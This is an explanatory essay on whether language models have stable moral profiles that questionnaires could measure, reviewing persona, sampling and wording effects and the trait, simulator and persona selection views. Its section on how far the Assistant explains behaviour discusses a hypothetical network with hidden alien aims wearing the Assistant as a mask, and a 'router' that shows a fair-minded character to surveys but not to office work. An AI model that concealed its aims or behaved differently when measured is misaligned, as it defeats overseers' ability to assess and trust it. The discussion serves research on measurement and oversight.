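# Whether a Language Model Has a Stable Moral Profile That Could Predict Its Behavior

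## What a moral profile of a language model would be

A moral profile is a set of scores showing how much weight a respondent gives to each of several moral concerns, such as preventing harm or respecting authority. Psychologists have long used questionnaires to draw up such profiles of people. In recent years researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many have taken the scores to describe the model. If they are right, a few dozen questions could help predict how a model will act when it advises a patient or sorts job applications. Researchers disagree about this, and part of the disagreement is over what such scores would describe.

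### One item, two answers

Suppose a researcher gives a model a statement from a standard questionnaire, "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn," in two different prompts. The first prompt contains only the statement and a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the model answers 3. The second adds an instruction to play a traditionalist, and the model answers 5.

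Those two ratings are invented, but the gap is realistic. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave the whole questionnaire to 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They had each model play 100 characters, one of which was the Christmas traditionalist. On the authority items, the models averaged 2.55 out of 5 with no character in the prompt and 4.58 as the traditionalist.

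The model gave the 3 without being asked to play a role, but that doesn't show that the 3 is its own answer. A chat model's response to a bare prompt comes from training that gave it a default character. To say whose answer the 3 is, one needs to know how the questionnaire turns ratings into a profile and how a model arrives at a rating.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The statement about children comes from the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), which is based on moral foundations theory. The theory holds that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct intuitive concerns. The questionnaire covers five of these: care (or harm), fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity.

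Thirty items count towards the scores. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant 15 considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong, such as whether someone was cruel, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second part, they rate their agreement with 15 statements, again from 0 to 5. The printed form has two further items, including one about whether someone was good at math, only to catch people who are not paying attention.

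Each foundation has six items, three from each part. For authority, the relevance items concern disrespect for authority, conformity to tradition, and chaos or disorder. The agreement items are the one about children, one about men and women having different roles in society, and one about a soldier obeying orders he disagrees with. On the paper form, the respondent adds up the six ratings for a total between 0 and 30. Studies of models often take the average instead, which gives a score between 0 and 5. The five averages make up the profile.

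The table below compares three profiles. The form gives totals for politically moderate Americans, and dividing them by six puts them on the same scale as the model averages that Costa and colleagues report.

| Foundation | An agreement item | US moderates | 15 models, no persona | 15 models as the traditionalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue. | 3.37 | 4.11 | 4.20 |
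| Fairness | Justice is the most important requirement for a society. | 3.42 | 4.41 | 3.61 |
| Loyalty | I am proud of my country's history. | 2.67 | 2.53 | 3.96 |
| Authority | Respect for authority is something all children need to learn. | 2.75 | 2.55 | 4.58 |
| Purity | Chastity is an important and valuable virtue. | 2.10 | 1.95 | 4.40 |

Without a persona, the models on average score well above American moderates on care and fairness and a little below them on loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals differ from moderates in roughly the same direction, but they score much lower on the last three. The models also differ widely from one another on authority, where GPT-4.1 scored 1.60 and DeepSeek V3 scored 3.20.

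A single model's foundation score can hide just as much. An authority score of 2.5 could come from six middling ratings, or from three 5s and three 0s. The format of the items matters too. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that a statistical description of the questionnaire fitted far better when it treated relevance items and agreement items as two different kinds. A person's score therefore partly reflects how the questions are put, and there is no obvious reason why models would be different.

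The other common instruments come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The longest one used with models has 57 short descriptions of people, which respondents rate from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and the ratings give scores on 19 values. Schwartz arranges these values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* that researchers can therefore also check whether a respondent's values relate to one another as a person's usually do.

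### How a model produces a rating

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far, it computes a number for every possible next token, and a formula converts these numbers into probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the prompt tells the model to begin its reply with a digit from 0 to 5, the rating is the first token of the reply.

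So behind a rating of 3 stands a spread of probabilities over six digits. If $z_n$ is the model's number for digit $n$, the probability of that digit among the six is

$$p_n = \frac{e^{z_n/T}}{e^{z_0/T} + e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_5/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading digit and a high one spreads it out. Say that at a temperature of 1 a model gives 50% to the digit 3, 30% to 4 and 20% to 2. Ask it ten times and several different ratings will probably turn up. At a temperature of 0.1 the same model gives more than 99% to the 3 and will look entirely settled, although nothing inside it has changed. Costa and colleagues ran their main comparison at 0.1, which makes the steadiness of an answer partly a product of the setting.

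Some providers let researchers see the probabilities, so they don't have to repeat each question, while others show only the chosen text. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) therefore used a probability-weighted average of the three most likely ratings for models from xAI and some from OpenAI, and the mean rating from ten separate queries for the others.

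The text so far matters more to a moral profile than the temperature does. It usually starts with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator of a service places before anything the user types. The earlier turns of the conversation come next, followed by the question. Any of this text can shift the probabilities of the six digits. Costa and colleagues therefore asked each question in a separate request, so that a model's answer to item 4 could not influence its answer to item 5. Rozen and colleagues put all 57 Schwartz items into one prompt, because they wanted to know whether the answers within a single conversation were consistent with one another.

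Earlier conversation on an unrelated subject can change a model's questionnaire scores. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) had a 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) exchange a few messages with a simulated user about chess, a history question, a poem, a grammar correction or a joke, then inserted a questionnaire item as the user's next message. The topic significantly shifted the scores on all ten Schwartz values. They always took the model's most probable answer, so random sampling cannot explain the shift. The model is old, and this result alone does not show how much newer models' scores would shift.

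### Where the default character comes from

Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a network to predict the next token in a large collection of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, whether that is a sermon or a quarrel on a forum. This training gives it no particular tendency to answer a questionnaire item as itself, since the text could equally be a form that a stranger is filling in.

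The later stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. It often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and the developer adjusts the network to make the preferred kind more likely. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) suggest in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* that this stage's emphasis on safety and fairness is one reason chat models lean so strongly towards avoiding harm.

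In this literature, a persona is a character whose answers the model produces. The traditionalist is a persona that a prompt sets up. The polite, helpful character that appears when the prompt names nobody is also a persona. Post-training sets it up, and it is usually called the Assistant. For a chat model, the condition that the published tables label "no persona" is more precisely the Assistant persona in a nearly empty conversation.

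### Whose profile?

The profile a questionnaire produces could belong to any of at least four things, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

The trained weights are the billions of numbers that training leaves in the network. Every persona runs on them, so an unqualified reference to the values of Llama 4 is most naturally read as referring to the weights. Yet the same weights can produce a low authority score under one prompt and a very high one under the next. A profile of the weights would have to persist through such changes. It might be a limit on how far any character can drift, or a pattern inside the network. There is some evidence of internal patterns. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that decoded the moral foundations from a network's internal activity. It also notes that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent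 identity of the person asking. However, being able to tell a matter of loyalty from a matter of purity is different from giving weight to either.

Most readers will take a language model's moral profile to belong to the Assistant persona, because that is the character they meet. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, an early study of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) assumed that the answers a model gives without a political prompt are the default it might give in any application. The study relies heavily on this assumption, which fails if the Assistant rates authority at 2 in a questionnaire and then consistently defers to authority when it drafts a news article.

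A persona set by a prompt can have its own moral profile, and some purposes call for that profile, such as when social scientists use models to stand in for survey respondents. How steady it is depends on the model and the character. In *Political Bias in LLMs*, Münker (2024) gave openly available models the questionnaire 50 times per character. The variance of Qwen 72B's answers was about ten times as high when it played a political moderate as when it had no persona (1.12 against 0.11), while Mixtral 8x7B's answers hardly varied in either case.

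Finally, a profile could describe the deployed product, which is a model plus its system prompt, temperature setting and any filters or documents the operator has added. A bank's customer service bot and a tutoring app may run on identical weights and behave quite differently. The operator can also change the product at any time. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes each commercial system as a changing process, unlike a fixed sample of people, and its answers as holding only for a particular prompt and set-up. Münker avoided commercial services because their owners may update a model without telling anyone. Someone who wants to predict behavior usually cares about the product, but the published scores mostly describe the Assistant with a bare prompt.

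### What it would take to forecast conduct

Psychologists generally use questionnaires to measure traits, which are lasting dispositions that cause similar conduct across many situations. A person with a strong trait of deference would tend to defer to a teacher, a doctor and a police officer, and would rate questionnaire items about authority highly. The questionnaire is useful because the same trait causes both the ratings and the conduct.

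How useful a score is for predicting behavior depends on its reliability and predictive validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would reappear if somebody repeated the measurement. If DeepSeek V3 scores above GPT-4.1 on authority today and again next week, the difference between them is reliable, but if the order changes with every run, the difference is mostly noise. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts behavior measured separately. A score that is mostly noise cannot forecast much, but even a reliable score may not forecast anything. For example, a model that habitually chooses high numbers will get similar scores next week, however it handles real moral problems.

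*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) illustrates one way to test predictive validity. The researchers asked 13 models for advice on a set of moral dilemmas, each tied to one foundation and one possible action. GPT-4o then judged whether the advice favored the action. A model's behavioral score for loyalty, for example, was the share of loyalty dilemmas in which its advice was in line with loyalty. The researchers could then compare this score with the model's loyalty score on the questionnaire. However, the test measured only what the models said, and the judge was another language model.

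There are two broad ways to interpret a mismatch between a model's questionnaire scores and its behavior. They draw on competing views of what a model is (a bearer of traits, a simulator of characters, or one trained character), but they can be described without deciding which view is right.

One hypothesis is that a model has a moral profile but the questionnaire fails to measure it. The items were written for humans, and some fit a model badly, since it has no country's history to be proud of and no commanding officer. A model might weigh moral concerns consistently when it acts and still give poor answers to questions about itself. In support of this hypothesis, models differ from each other in patterned ways. When Kirgis had 21 models rate short descriptions of wrongdoing, models from the same company tended to give similar ratings. Lee and colleagues found that when seven models of the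 GPT-4o and Claude 3 generation role-played as 200 randomly generated people, around 90% of their answers on care and on fairness stayed within two neighboring points of the six-point scale.

The rival hypothesis is that a model has no single profile. On this view, a questionnaire measures well enough how a model answers questionnaires in a given context, but the model weighs moral concerns differently in another context, with no more basic set of weights underneath. Kovač and colleagues take this position and argue that nobody can use a model without putting it into some perspective. Rozen and colleagues' findings fit this view. Under a plain prompt, GPT-4 and five other models did not reproduce the human pattern in which compatible values rise and fall together. They came close when the prompt told them to answer as a person who holds a particular value, so the coherence seems to come from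 the assigned character. The plain-prompt result is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because 300 runs of one default character are not equivalent to a sample of 300 people.

The difference matters in practice to anyone forecasting a model's behavior. A city might want a model to sort complaints against its police, but worry that the model will side with the officers. If the model has a profile that the questionnaire misses, the city should look for a better test, perhaps one built from many small decisions, and could then expect the result to carry over to new complaints and to other jobs. If the model has no single profile, a better general test will not help. The city would have to test the model on police complaints, using the system prompt it plans to use, and test it again whenever somebody edits that prompt.

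Prediction would still be possible in that case. The traditionalist's high authority score is expected, so conduct can vary with context in a predictable way. The forecaster would then need to know how a model's answers change from one context to another, which takes many more measurements than a single profile does. Each of the two hypotheses could also be partly right. The 200 random characters that Lee and colleagues used changed the models' answers on authority and purity much more than those on care and fairness, so a forecaster might rely on a general score for harm but have to test deference to authority separately for each job.

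## The trait, simulator and persona selection views

What kind of thing a language model is partly determines whether a forecaster should expect its questionnaire score to carry over from one job to another. On the trait view, a model has lasting dispositions of its own, which a good test can measure and compare. On the simulator view, a model produces characters, and any dispositions belong to them. On the persona selection view, post-training refines one of those characters, the Assistant, whose dispositions explain most of what users see. The views share some assumptions and lead to the same forecast for several common experiments.

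### Three ideas of a human trait

Psychologists do not agree on what it means for a person to have a trait. The simplest view is that a trait is a person's average level of some behavior. If one nurse defers to her superiors in 70% of disagreements over a year and another does so in 40%, the first is more deferential, even though she sometimes argues. A foundation score treats a moral concern this way, as the average of six ratings.

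The psychologist William Fleeson proposed treating a trait as a distribution of states, meaning how often a person behaves in each way from moment to moment. Two nurses could both average 5 on a ten-point scale of deference, even if one nearly always scores between 4 and 6 and the other scores anywhere from 1 to 9. If each nurse's spread is the same next month, it is a stable fact about that nurse. A forecaster who knew only the averages would miss that the second nurse will be hard to predict on any given day.

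Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda looked for stability in how a person responds to particular situations. One nurse might defer to surgeons nine times in ten and to managers one time in ten, while another does the reverse. If both deal with surgeons and managers equally often, both defer half the time, so their averages are the same. Someone who knows how each nurse responds to surgeons and to managers can still predict her behavior well.

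A model could have a trait in any of these senses. For example, it might rely on official sources whenever it writes a news article and question them whenever it gives legal advice. A single authority score would be wrong about at least one of these tasks, even though the model would have a stable if-then pattern. Poor agreement between tasks is therefore evidence against an average-level trait but not against an if-then trait. The situations in an if-then pattern have to be broad enough to cover prompts that nobody has tried yet, because a list with a separate entry for every prompt would fit any behavior and could not predict how the model would respond to a new prompt.

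### The trait view

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) applied psychologists' standards for human questionnaires to 18 models, including Google's PaLM, the Llama 2 family and GPT-4o. The study measured personality rather than morality. Each model took two tests of the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience), one with 300 items and the other with 44, and 11 tests of related matters such as aggression and creativity.

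Psychologists check a test by looking at how scores vary together across many people, but a single model is only one respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues created variation by changing the prompt. They combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

The tests worked well on the larger post-trained models and failed on every base model. For GPT-4o, the average correlation between a trait's scores on the long and short tests was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. For the three Llama 2 base models, it was about zero. Post-training mattered more than size, but larger post-trained models generally did better than smaller ones. The correlation for Mistral 7B Instruct, a small post-trained model, was only 0.28.

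They then checked the test scores against social media posts. They combined the 50 biographies with prompts that used adjectives such as "talkative" and "silent" to set one trait at a time to one of nine levels, which produced 2,250 characters. Four models took the long test and wrote posts as each character, and separate software rated the personality in the posts. The ratings correlated with the test scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

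Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the test accurately captures personality that a model also shows in its behavior. But a prompt that asks for an extremely anxious character both raises the neuroticism score and makes the posts anxious, so the two will correlate as long as the model follows the prompt in both tasks. The correlation shows how consistently a model can play an assigned character. It does not show that GPT-4o with no assigned character has a personality that carries over from a questionnaire to a post.

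The researchers' own wording is compatible with the simulator view. They call the traits "synthetic," and the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, describes how the models' style of response can mimic human traits. Serapio-García says in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an announcement from his Cambridge college, that models can reliably change how they mimic personality depending on the user.

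Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, avoid the question of what lies behind the behavior. They define a trait entirely by what a model does. A researcher first picks a distribution of inputs, such as a set of questions, and a measure $m$ that turns a batch of inputs and responses into a score. The measure could be the percentage of questions that the model answers truthfully. A trait is a particular score $s$, and the model shows it consistently to the extent that its scores stay close to $s$ from batch to batch. If $B$ is a batch drawn at random, the distance is

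$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m(B)-s)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(m(B)\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[m(B)]-s\big)^2$$

The first term on the right is how much the scores vary, and the second is how far their average lies from $s$. A model that answers at random can score 50% on one batch by luck, but it has the trait only if it gets that score repeatedly. In a first demonstration, Ward and colleagues put 100 yes-or-no questions about gay and transgender people to OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and repeated the sampling 100 times. GPT-4 expressed the least hostility and varied the least.

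A trait in this sense belongs to a model together with a set of inputs. This is more careful than a claim about the model in general, but the choice of inputs can hide patterns in the model's behavior. Suppose a model defers to every doctor and to no police officer. Large batches that mix the two kinds of question evenly will all score close to 50%, so the model will count as consistently half-deferential. A researcher would have to score the two kinds of question separately to find the if-then pattern.

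Ward and colleagues also ask whether a trait lasts through a conversation. They call a trait stationary if the distribution of scores stays the same from one part of the conversation to the next, and reflective if the model's expected score matches the behavior already in the conversation. To tell these apart, they filled the start of a conversation with answers they had chosen, then measured what the model did next. GPT-4's willingness to give harmful answers hardly depended on the earlier answers, while davinci, an older OpenAI model, tended to mirror them.

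GPT-4's truthfulness was less steady. After ten question-and-answer pairs, its average truthfulness changed little regardless of their content, but its scores varied much more when most of the answers were false. After longer runs of false answers, its average fell too. The other two models' averages did not change in this test, and Ward and colleagues suspect that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern. If they are right, a more capable model could have less stationary traits in long conversations. All of these tests used multiple-choice answers and models that are now old.

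If dispositions belong to the model itself, asking the same questions again should produce much the same score. A persona prompt may still move the ratings, since people can act a part too, but the model's own level should still affect them. With no persona, GPT-4.1 rates authority lower than DeepSeek V3 does, so it should also rate it lower when both play the same traditionalist. When the task changes, the models that scored high on authority should defer more than the others. Someone who holds the if-then version of this view would drop this last expectation and expect only that each model's pattern across tasks will repeat.

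### The simulator view

Before capable language models existed, people who thought about advanced AI mostly imagined three designs. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *janus simulators* lists them as an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders and an oracle that answers questions. In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, a writer using the name Janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that GPT models are none of these, because training had rewarded them only for predicting text. A model that predicts text well can continue a story about an agent, a genie or an oracle, and it can stop writing as that character when the scene changes.

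Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which determine how a person moves through a room and how a rock falls, regardless of what the person is trying to do. The model is likewise a general rule for producing the next piece of text. Janus uses the term "simulacra" for the characters that appear when the rule runs. These characters can have goals and values, and two in the same story can want opposite things.

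Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add an account of which character answers. They find it helpful but inexact to compare a dialogue system to an actor, because an actor knows the part before the play begins. In their account, the system has no single fixed character but a range of characters who could all have produced the conversation so far, which they call a superposition of simulacra. Each new exchange narrows the range, much as performers in improvised theater discover who they are playing as the scene goes on.

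The idea has a simple mathematical form. Let $w_k$ be the weight that the text so far gives to character $k$, and let $P_k(n)$ be the probability that this character would answer $n$. The probability that the model answers $n$ is then

$$P(n) = \sum_k w_k\,P_k(n)$$

In a simple example, the model plays one of two equally likely characters, either a conservative who agrees with any given authority item 90% of the time or a liberal who agrees 20% of the time. If a researcher sends each item in a separate request, the model agrees with each one 55% of the time, and its answers are independent. If the items follow one another in a single conversation, the first answer is evidence of which character the model is playing. After an agreement, the probability that it is playing the conservative rises from 50% to about 82%, and the chance that it agrees with the next item rises to 77%. After a disagreement,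 the chance that it agrees with the next item falls to 28%.

If the simulator view is right, answers within one conversation should be more consistent with each other than answers to separate requests, and repeated conversations should differ from one another roughly as people do. Rozen and colleagues ran a plain prompt 300 times, and the answers did not show the human pattern of values, although a wide range of characters should have come closer to it. Perhaps post-training left the models with so few characters to simulate that the runs differed mainly by chance. In that case, the simulator view describes a base model better than a chat model.

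Kovač and colleagues use the idea of superposition to criticize value questionnaires. They describe a model as a superposition of perspectives, each with its own values, rather than as an individual. They report that unrelated changes in the conversation shifted models' scores more than years of development shift people's. They also separate three kinds of stability. A group's average score may stay the same, its members may keep their order relative to one another, or each member's values may keep the same order. This distinction is useful to a forecaster. If a chat about chess lowered every model's authority score by half a point, no score would be stable, but a buyer could still tell which model scores highest on authority.

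#### Does the simulator have values of its own?

If the simulator view is right, asking for the network's own moral values may be a category mistake, which means applying to one kind of thing a property that only another kind can have. The laws of physics govern generous people and thieves alike, but the laws themselves can't be generous. Similarly, a network that can continue a sermon as readily as a swindler's letter has shown no preference for either, and an average of the preacher's and the swindler's answers would describe neither character.

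Researchers can still ask which characters the network produces most often after a bare prompt, or how much instruction it takes to produce a rare one. The answers are facts about the network, and someone could call them its moral profile, but they would describe which characters it tends to produce. A network may mostly produce liberal characters without having political views itself. A score of this kind could help predict which character will appear, but it could not explain that character's behavior as the result of a value the network holds.

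The argument is strongest for base models. Post-training could in principle give a network preferences that belong to no character, in which case the question of what the network itself values would have an answer.

The simulator view implies that questionnaire scores vary less under resampling when the text identifies a speaker more clearly. A base model with a bare prompt should give scattered ratings, and a detailed persona should make them steadier. Persona prompts should also bring the scores close to what the character would answer. Two capable models that have learned from similar text should therefore agree more when both answer as a traditionalist than when neither has a persona, and it should matter little which of them rated authority higher by default. A new task should change the score whenever it suggests a different speaker. The score from a bare prompt would be one character's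 score among many, so it would not be especially useful for predicting the others.

### The persona selection view

The persona selection view starts from the same account of pre-training and gives one character a special place. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set it out in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026). They present it as a synthesis of earlier proposals, including those of Janus and Shanahan.

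They describe training as a change in beliefs about a character. Pre-training leaves the network with many hypotheses about what the "Assistant" in a dialogue might be like, for example helpful, rude or manipulative. Each example in post-training pairs an input $x$ with a response $y$, and it counts as evidence for the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have responded that way. For a hypothesis $h$, the rule is roughly the one that statisticians use to revise a belief:

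$$P(h \mid x,y) \propto P(y \mid x,h)\,P(h)$$

Suppose a user says that a doctor has told her to double a dose, and training rewards a response advising her to check with a pharmacist. A character who readily questions experts might respond like that 60% of the time, and a deferential one 20%. The example would then triple the odds of the questioning character relative to the deferential one. Afterwards, the Assistant might give lower ratings to questionnaire items about obedience, even though no training example mentioned soldiers or children. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain some surprising effects of training, such as why harmful behavior spreads to other topics after a model learns to write insecure code.

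On the persona selection view, traits belong to the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs people can sensibly discuss even though he never existed. It therefore makes sense to ask about the Assistant's moral profile. The "no persona" score also has a special status that it lacks on the simulator view, because it comes from the character who does most of the tasks users ask for.

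Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, so chance and the conversation can still affect which version appears. For instance, a long run of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests can act as evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. They do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character in every context, and they accept that the network sometimes plays the Assistant badly or drops the character.

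#### How much does the Assistant explain?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether someone who fully understood the Assistant could still be surprised by what an AI system does. They call this the question of exhaustiveness and describe a range of answers. At one end is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, in which the network has its own aims, possibly very alien ones, and wears the Assistant as a mask for as long as that serves them. A perfect profile of the Assistant would then fail to predict the system's behavior exactly when the network's aims required it to act differently from the Assistant.

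At the other end, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside it. Only the people in the simulation have goals. Post-training may have added simple mechanisms, such as a filter that blocks certain content, but none with goals of its own. If this view is right, a forecaster needs little more than a profile of the Assistant.

An intermediate possibility is what Marks and colleagues call a router, a simple learned mechanism that decides which character appears. In their example, a developer trains a system to hold users' attention, and the network learns to switch to a new character whenever the user seems bored. No single character wants to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole behaves as if it did. A router could make moral questionnaires misleading by sending anything that looks like a survey to a cautious, fair-minded character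 and office work to another. The questionnaire would then give the same profile every time, but that profile would be of little use for predicting how the model behaves in office work.

When Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it wrote what looked like the inside of a data file, as a base model might. They count this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth picture, since a network with firm aims of its own should show them outside chats too. In another experiment, which gives that picture some support, they wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decided between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, then had the model finish the user's sentence. In one version, the model gave an 88% chance to the side leading to the preferred task and 1% to the other. It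 leaned the same way across many versions, while its base model usually stayed near 50%.

So the Assistant's preferences can influence text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. On the shoggoth picture, the network itself may have taken on these preferences. On the operating system picture, post-training may have made the Assistant's traits more likely in every character, which Marks and colleagues call persona leakage. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles which explanation is right.

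Marks and colleagues are also unsure how long the view will hold. They expect characters from pre-training to dominate partly because reusing them is an easy way for a network to satisfy post-training, and partly because post-training may mostly draw out existing abilities. Longer post-training weakens the second reason, since it gives a network more chances to learn something new. Anthropic notes that the scale of post-training grew substantially in 2025. As far as Marks and colleagues could tell informally, the view did not become less useful that year, but they think it could become much less useful in future.

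#### Objections and replies

A commenter on the post objected that the view explains results too easily once they are known, and that its supporters could have explained the opposite result equally well for most of the evidence. An author replied with cases where it seemed clear which result the view favored. For example, a model trained on old-fashioned names for birds also began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. The commenter conceded that the opposite result would have been harder to present as a success, but stood by the general objection and asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

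The complaint is stronger for questionnaires than for bird names. The view allows the conversation to bring out different versions of the Assistant, so a supporter can explain steady scores by saying the distribution of versions is narrow, and unsteady scores by saying it is wide. For a fair test, someone would have to predict beforehand how far a particular context should move the character.

Another reader doubted that the distinction between the Assistant and the network would survive much heavier reinforcement learning. He expected training to keep reshaping the same character while the network became less like a text predictor. An author compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which share an origin but now look very different. If training does this, the character could end up resembling nobody in the original training text. "The Assistant's traits" and "the model's traits" would then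 mean much the same thing, and the persona selection view would become a trait view.

For current chat models, persona selection implies steady scores from a bare prompt, because post-training has already settled most of the speaker's character. A vaguely described persona could give less steady scores than the Assistant, as it did for one of Münker's models but not for another. Persona prompts should move scores about as far as they would under the simulator view, perhaps with a slight pull back towards the Assistant. The traditionalist's high care score in the previous section's table might come from that pull, or simply from traditionalists caring about suffering. If a task assigns no persona, the Assistant still does it, so its profile should mostly carry over.

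### Where the forecasts differ

The table uses the average-level version of the trait view and the operating system version of the persona selection view. Under the shoggoth or router version of persona selection, both kinds of carry-over would be less certain.

| Test | Trait view | Simulator view | Persona selection view | Same forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a chat model again, no persona | Steady scores | Steady only if the prompt makes clear who is speaking | Steady scores | Trait and persona selection agree; the simulator view allows either result |
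| Ask a base model again, no persona | Steady scores, if base models have traits | Scattered scores | Scattered scores | Simulator and persona selection agree |
| Assign the same persona to several models | Scores move, and models keep their default order | Scores move to the character's level, and the default order fades | As for the simulator view, with a possible pull towards the Assistant | All three expect movement; they differ on the order |
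| Change the task, no persona | Default score carries over | Score follows the speaker whom the task suggests | Default score mostly carries over | Trait and persona selection agree |

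## How sampling, wording and response habits move the score

The trait view and the persona selection view both predict steady scores when a researcher retests a chat model without assigning it a persona. The researcher can resample the answer by sending the identical prompt again. She can also shuffle the items, reword them, swap the order of the answer options, or replace some statements with their opposites and score those in reverse. The moral content stays the same in every case, so a model that gives a lot of weight to authority should get about the same authority score each time.

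Scores hold up well under some of these changes and badly under others. So far, they have held up worst in tests that use opposite statements. These tests suggest that much of the difference between models' scores comes from a habit of choosing high or low numbers, whatever the item is about.

### Early results with survey questions

Some of the first evidence came from ordinary surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They recorded how much probability each model gave to the letters A, B and so on, then repeated the questions with the answers in other orders. If a model chooses by content, its preferred answer will stand next to each letter equally often over all the orders. With $k$ options, it should pick A with probability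 $1/k$, and the researchers call any departure from this A-bias:

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

A model that picks A 80% of the time when there are two options has an A-bias of 0.3.

Every model had a substantial bias toward the option labeled A, and post-trained models had about as much of it as base models. Averaging over all the orders of the options cancels this bias. After averaging, base models gave nearly equal probability to every answer, while the answers of post-trained models varied more from one question to the next. A researcher who used only one order could have drawn the wrong conclusion. When the question was about a person's sex, for instance, reversing the two options could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women.

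A related bias is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports acquiescence effects in opposite directions in two sizes of the same model, Llama 2 7B and 13B, and large effects from the order of the options. All these models are old, and few of the questions were moral. But answers to moral dilemmas also depend on formatting. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's choice.

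### Shuffled and reworded items

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues ran a much larger test, called PERSIST, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. They used two personality questionnaires, one on the Big Five traits and the other on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, with 71 items in total, all answered on a 5-point scale. They put the items into 250 random orders, wrote 100 paraphrases of each item with another language model's help, and collected more than 2 million responses.

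The abstract gives the number of open models as 25, but the methods section lists 29 models, including two Claude models, which are not open. According to the methods section, only the tests of reasoning included the Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models. That leaves 23 for the other tests, the same number as in the comparisons between large and small models, where 19 had fewer than 50 billion parameters (the trained numbers in the network) and four had more.

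Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. The standard deviation measures how far a model's answers to one question typically lie from their average. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 once has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the figure is compatible with fairly steady answers. If the answers to nine questions, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.1. The answers in PERSIST may not have varied independently, however, because in most of the tests the model could see its earlier answers.

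Those earlier answers are also why order mattered. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the model always gave its most probable answer and sampling added almost no variation. If each item had come in a separate request, shuffling the items could not have changed any prompt. Tosato and colleagues confirm that shuffling causes variation only when the conversation history is present. The apparent effect of order is therefore an effect of the text that comes before the question, as in the experiment where Kovač and colleagues inserted a chat about chess.

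When Tosato and colleagues compared runs with and without the history, the 19 smaller models gave much more variable answers with it, and the four larger ones gave steadier answers. The simulator view could explain the small models' behavior, since different early answers could steer different runs towards different characters. The small models might also just be copying the numbers they had already given. The large models behaved more as the persona selection view predicts, as if the speaker's character were already settled and the earlier answers only confirmed it. Four models are too few to show that size alone makes the difference.

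Paraphrasing had the opposite pattern, adding variation beyond that from shuffling in the four larger models but not reliably in the smaller ones. Perhaps large models pick up subtle differences in meaning that small ones miss. If so, some of the added variation comes from models responding to content, and a paraphrase that its writers consider equivalent may be a slightly different question.

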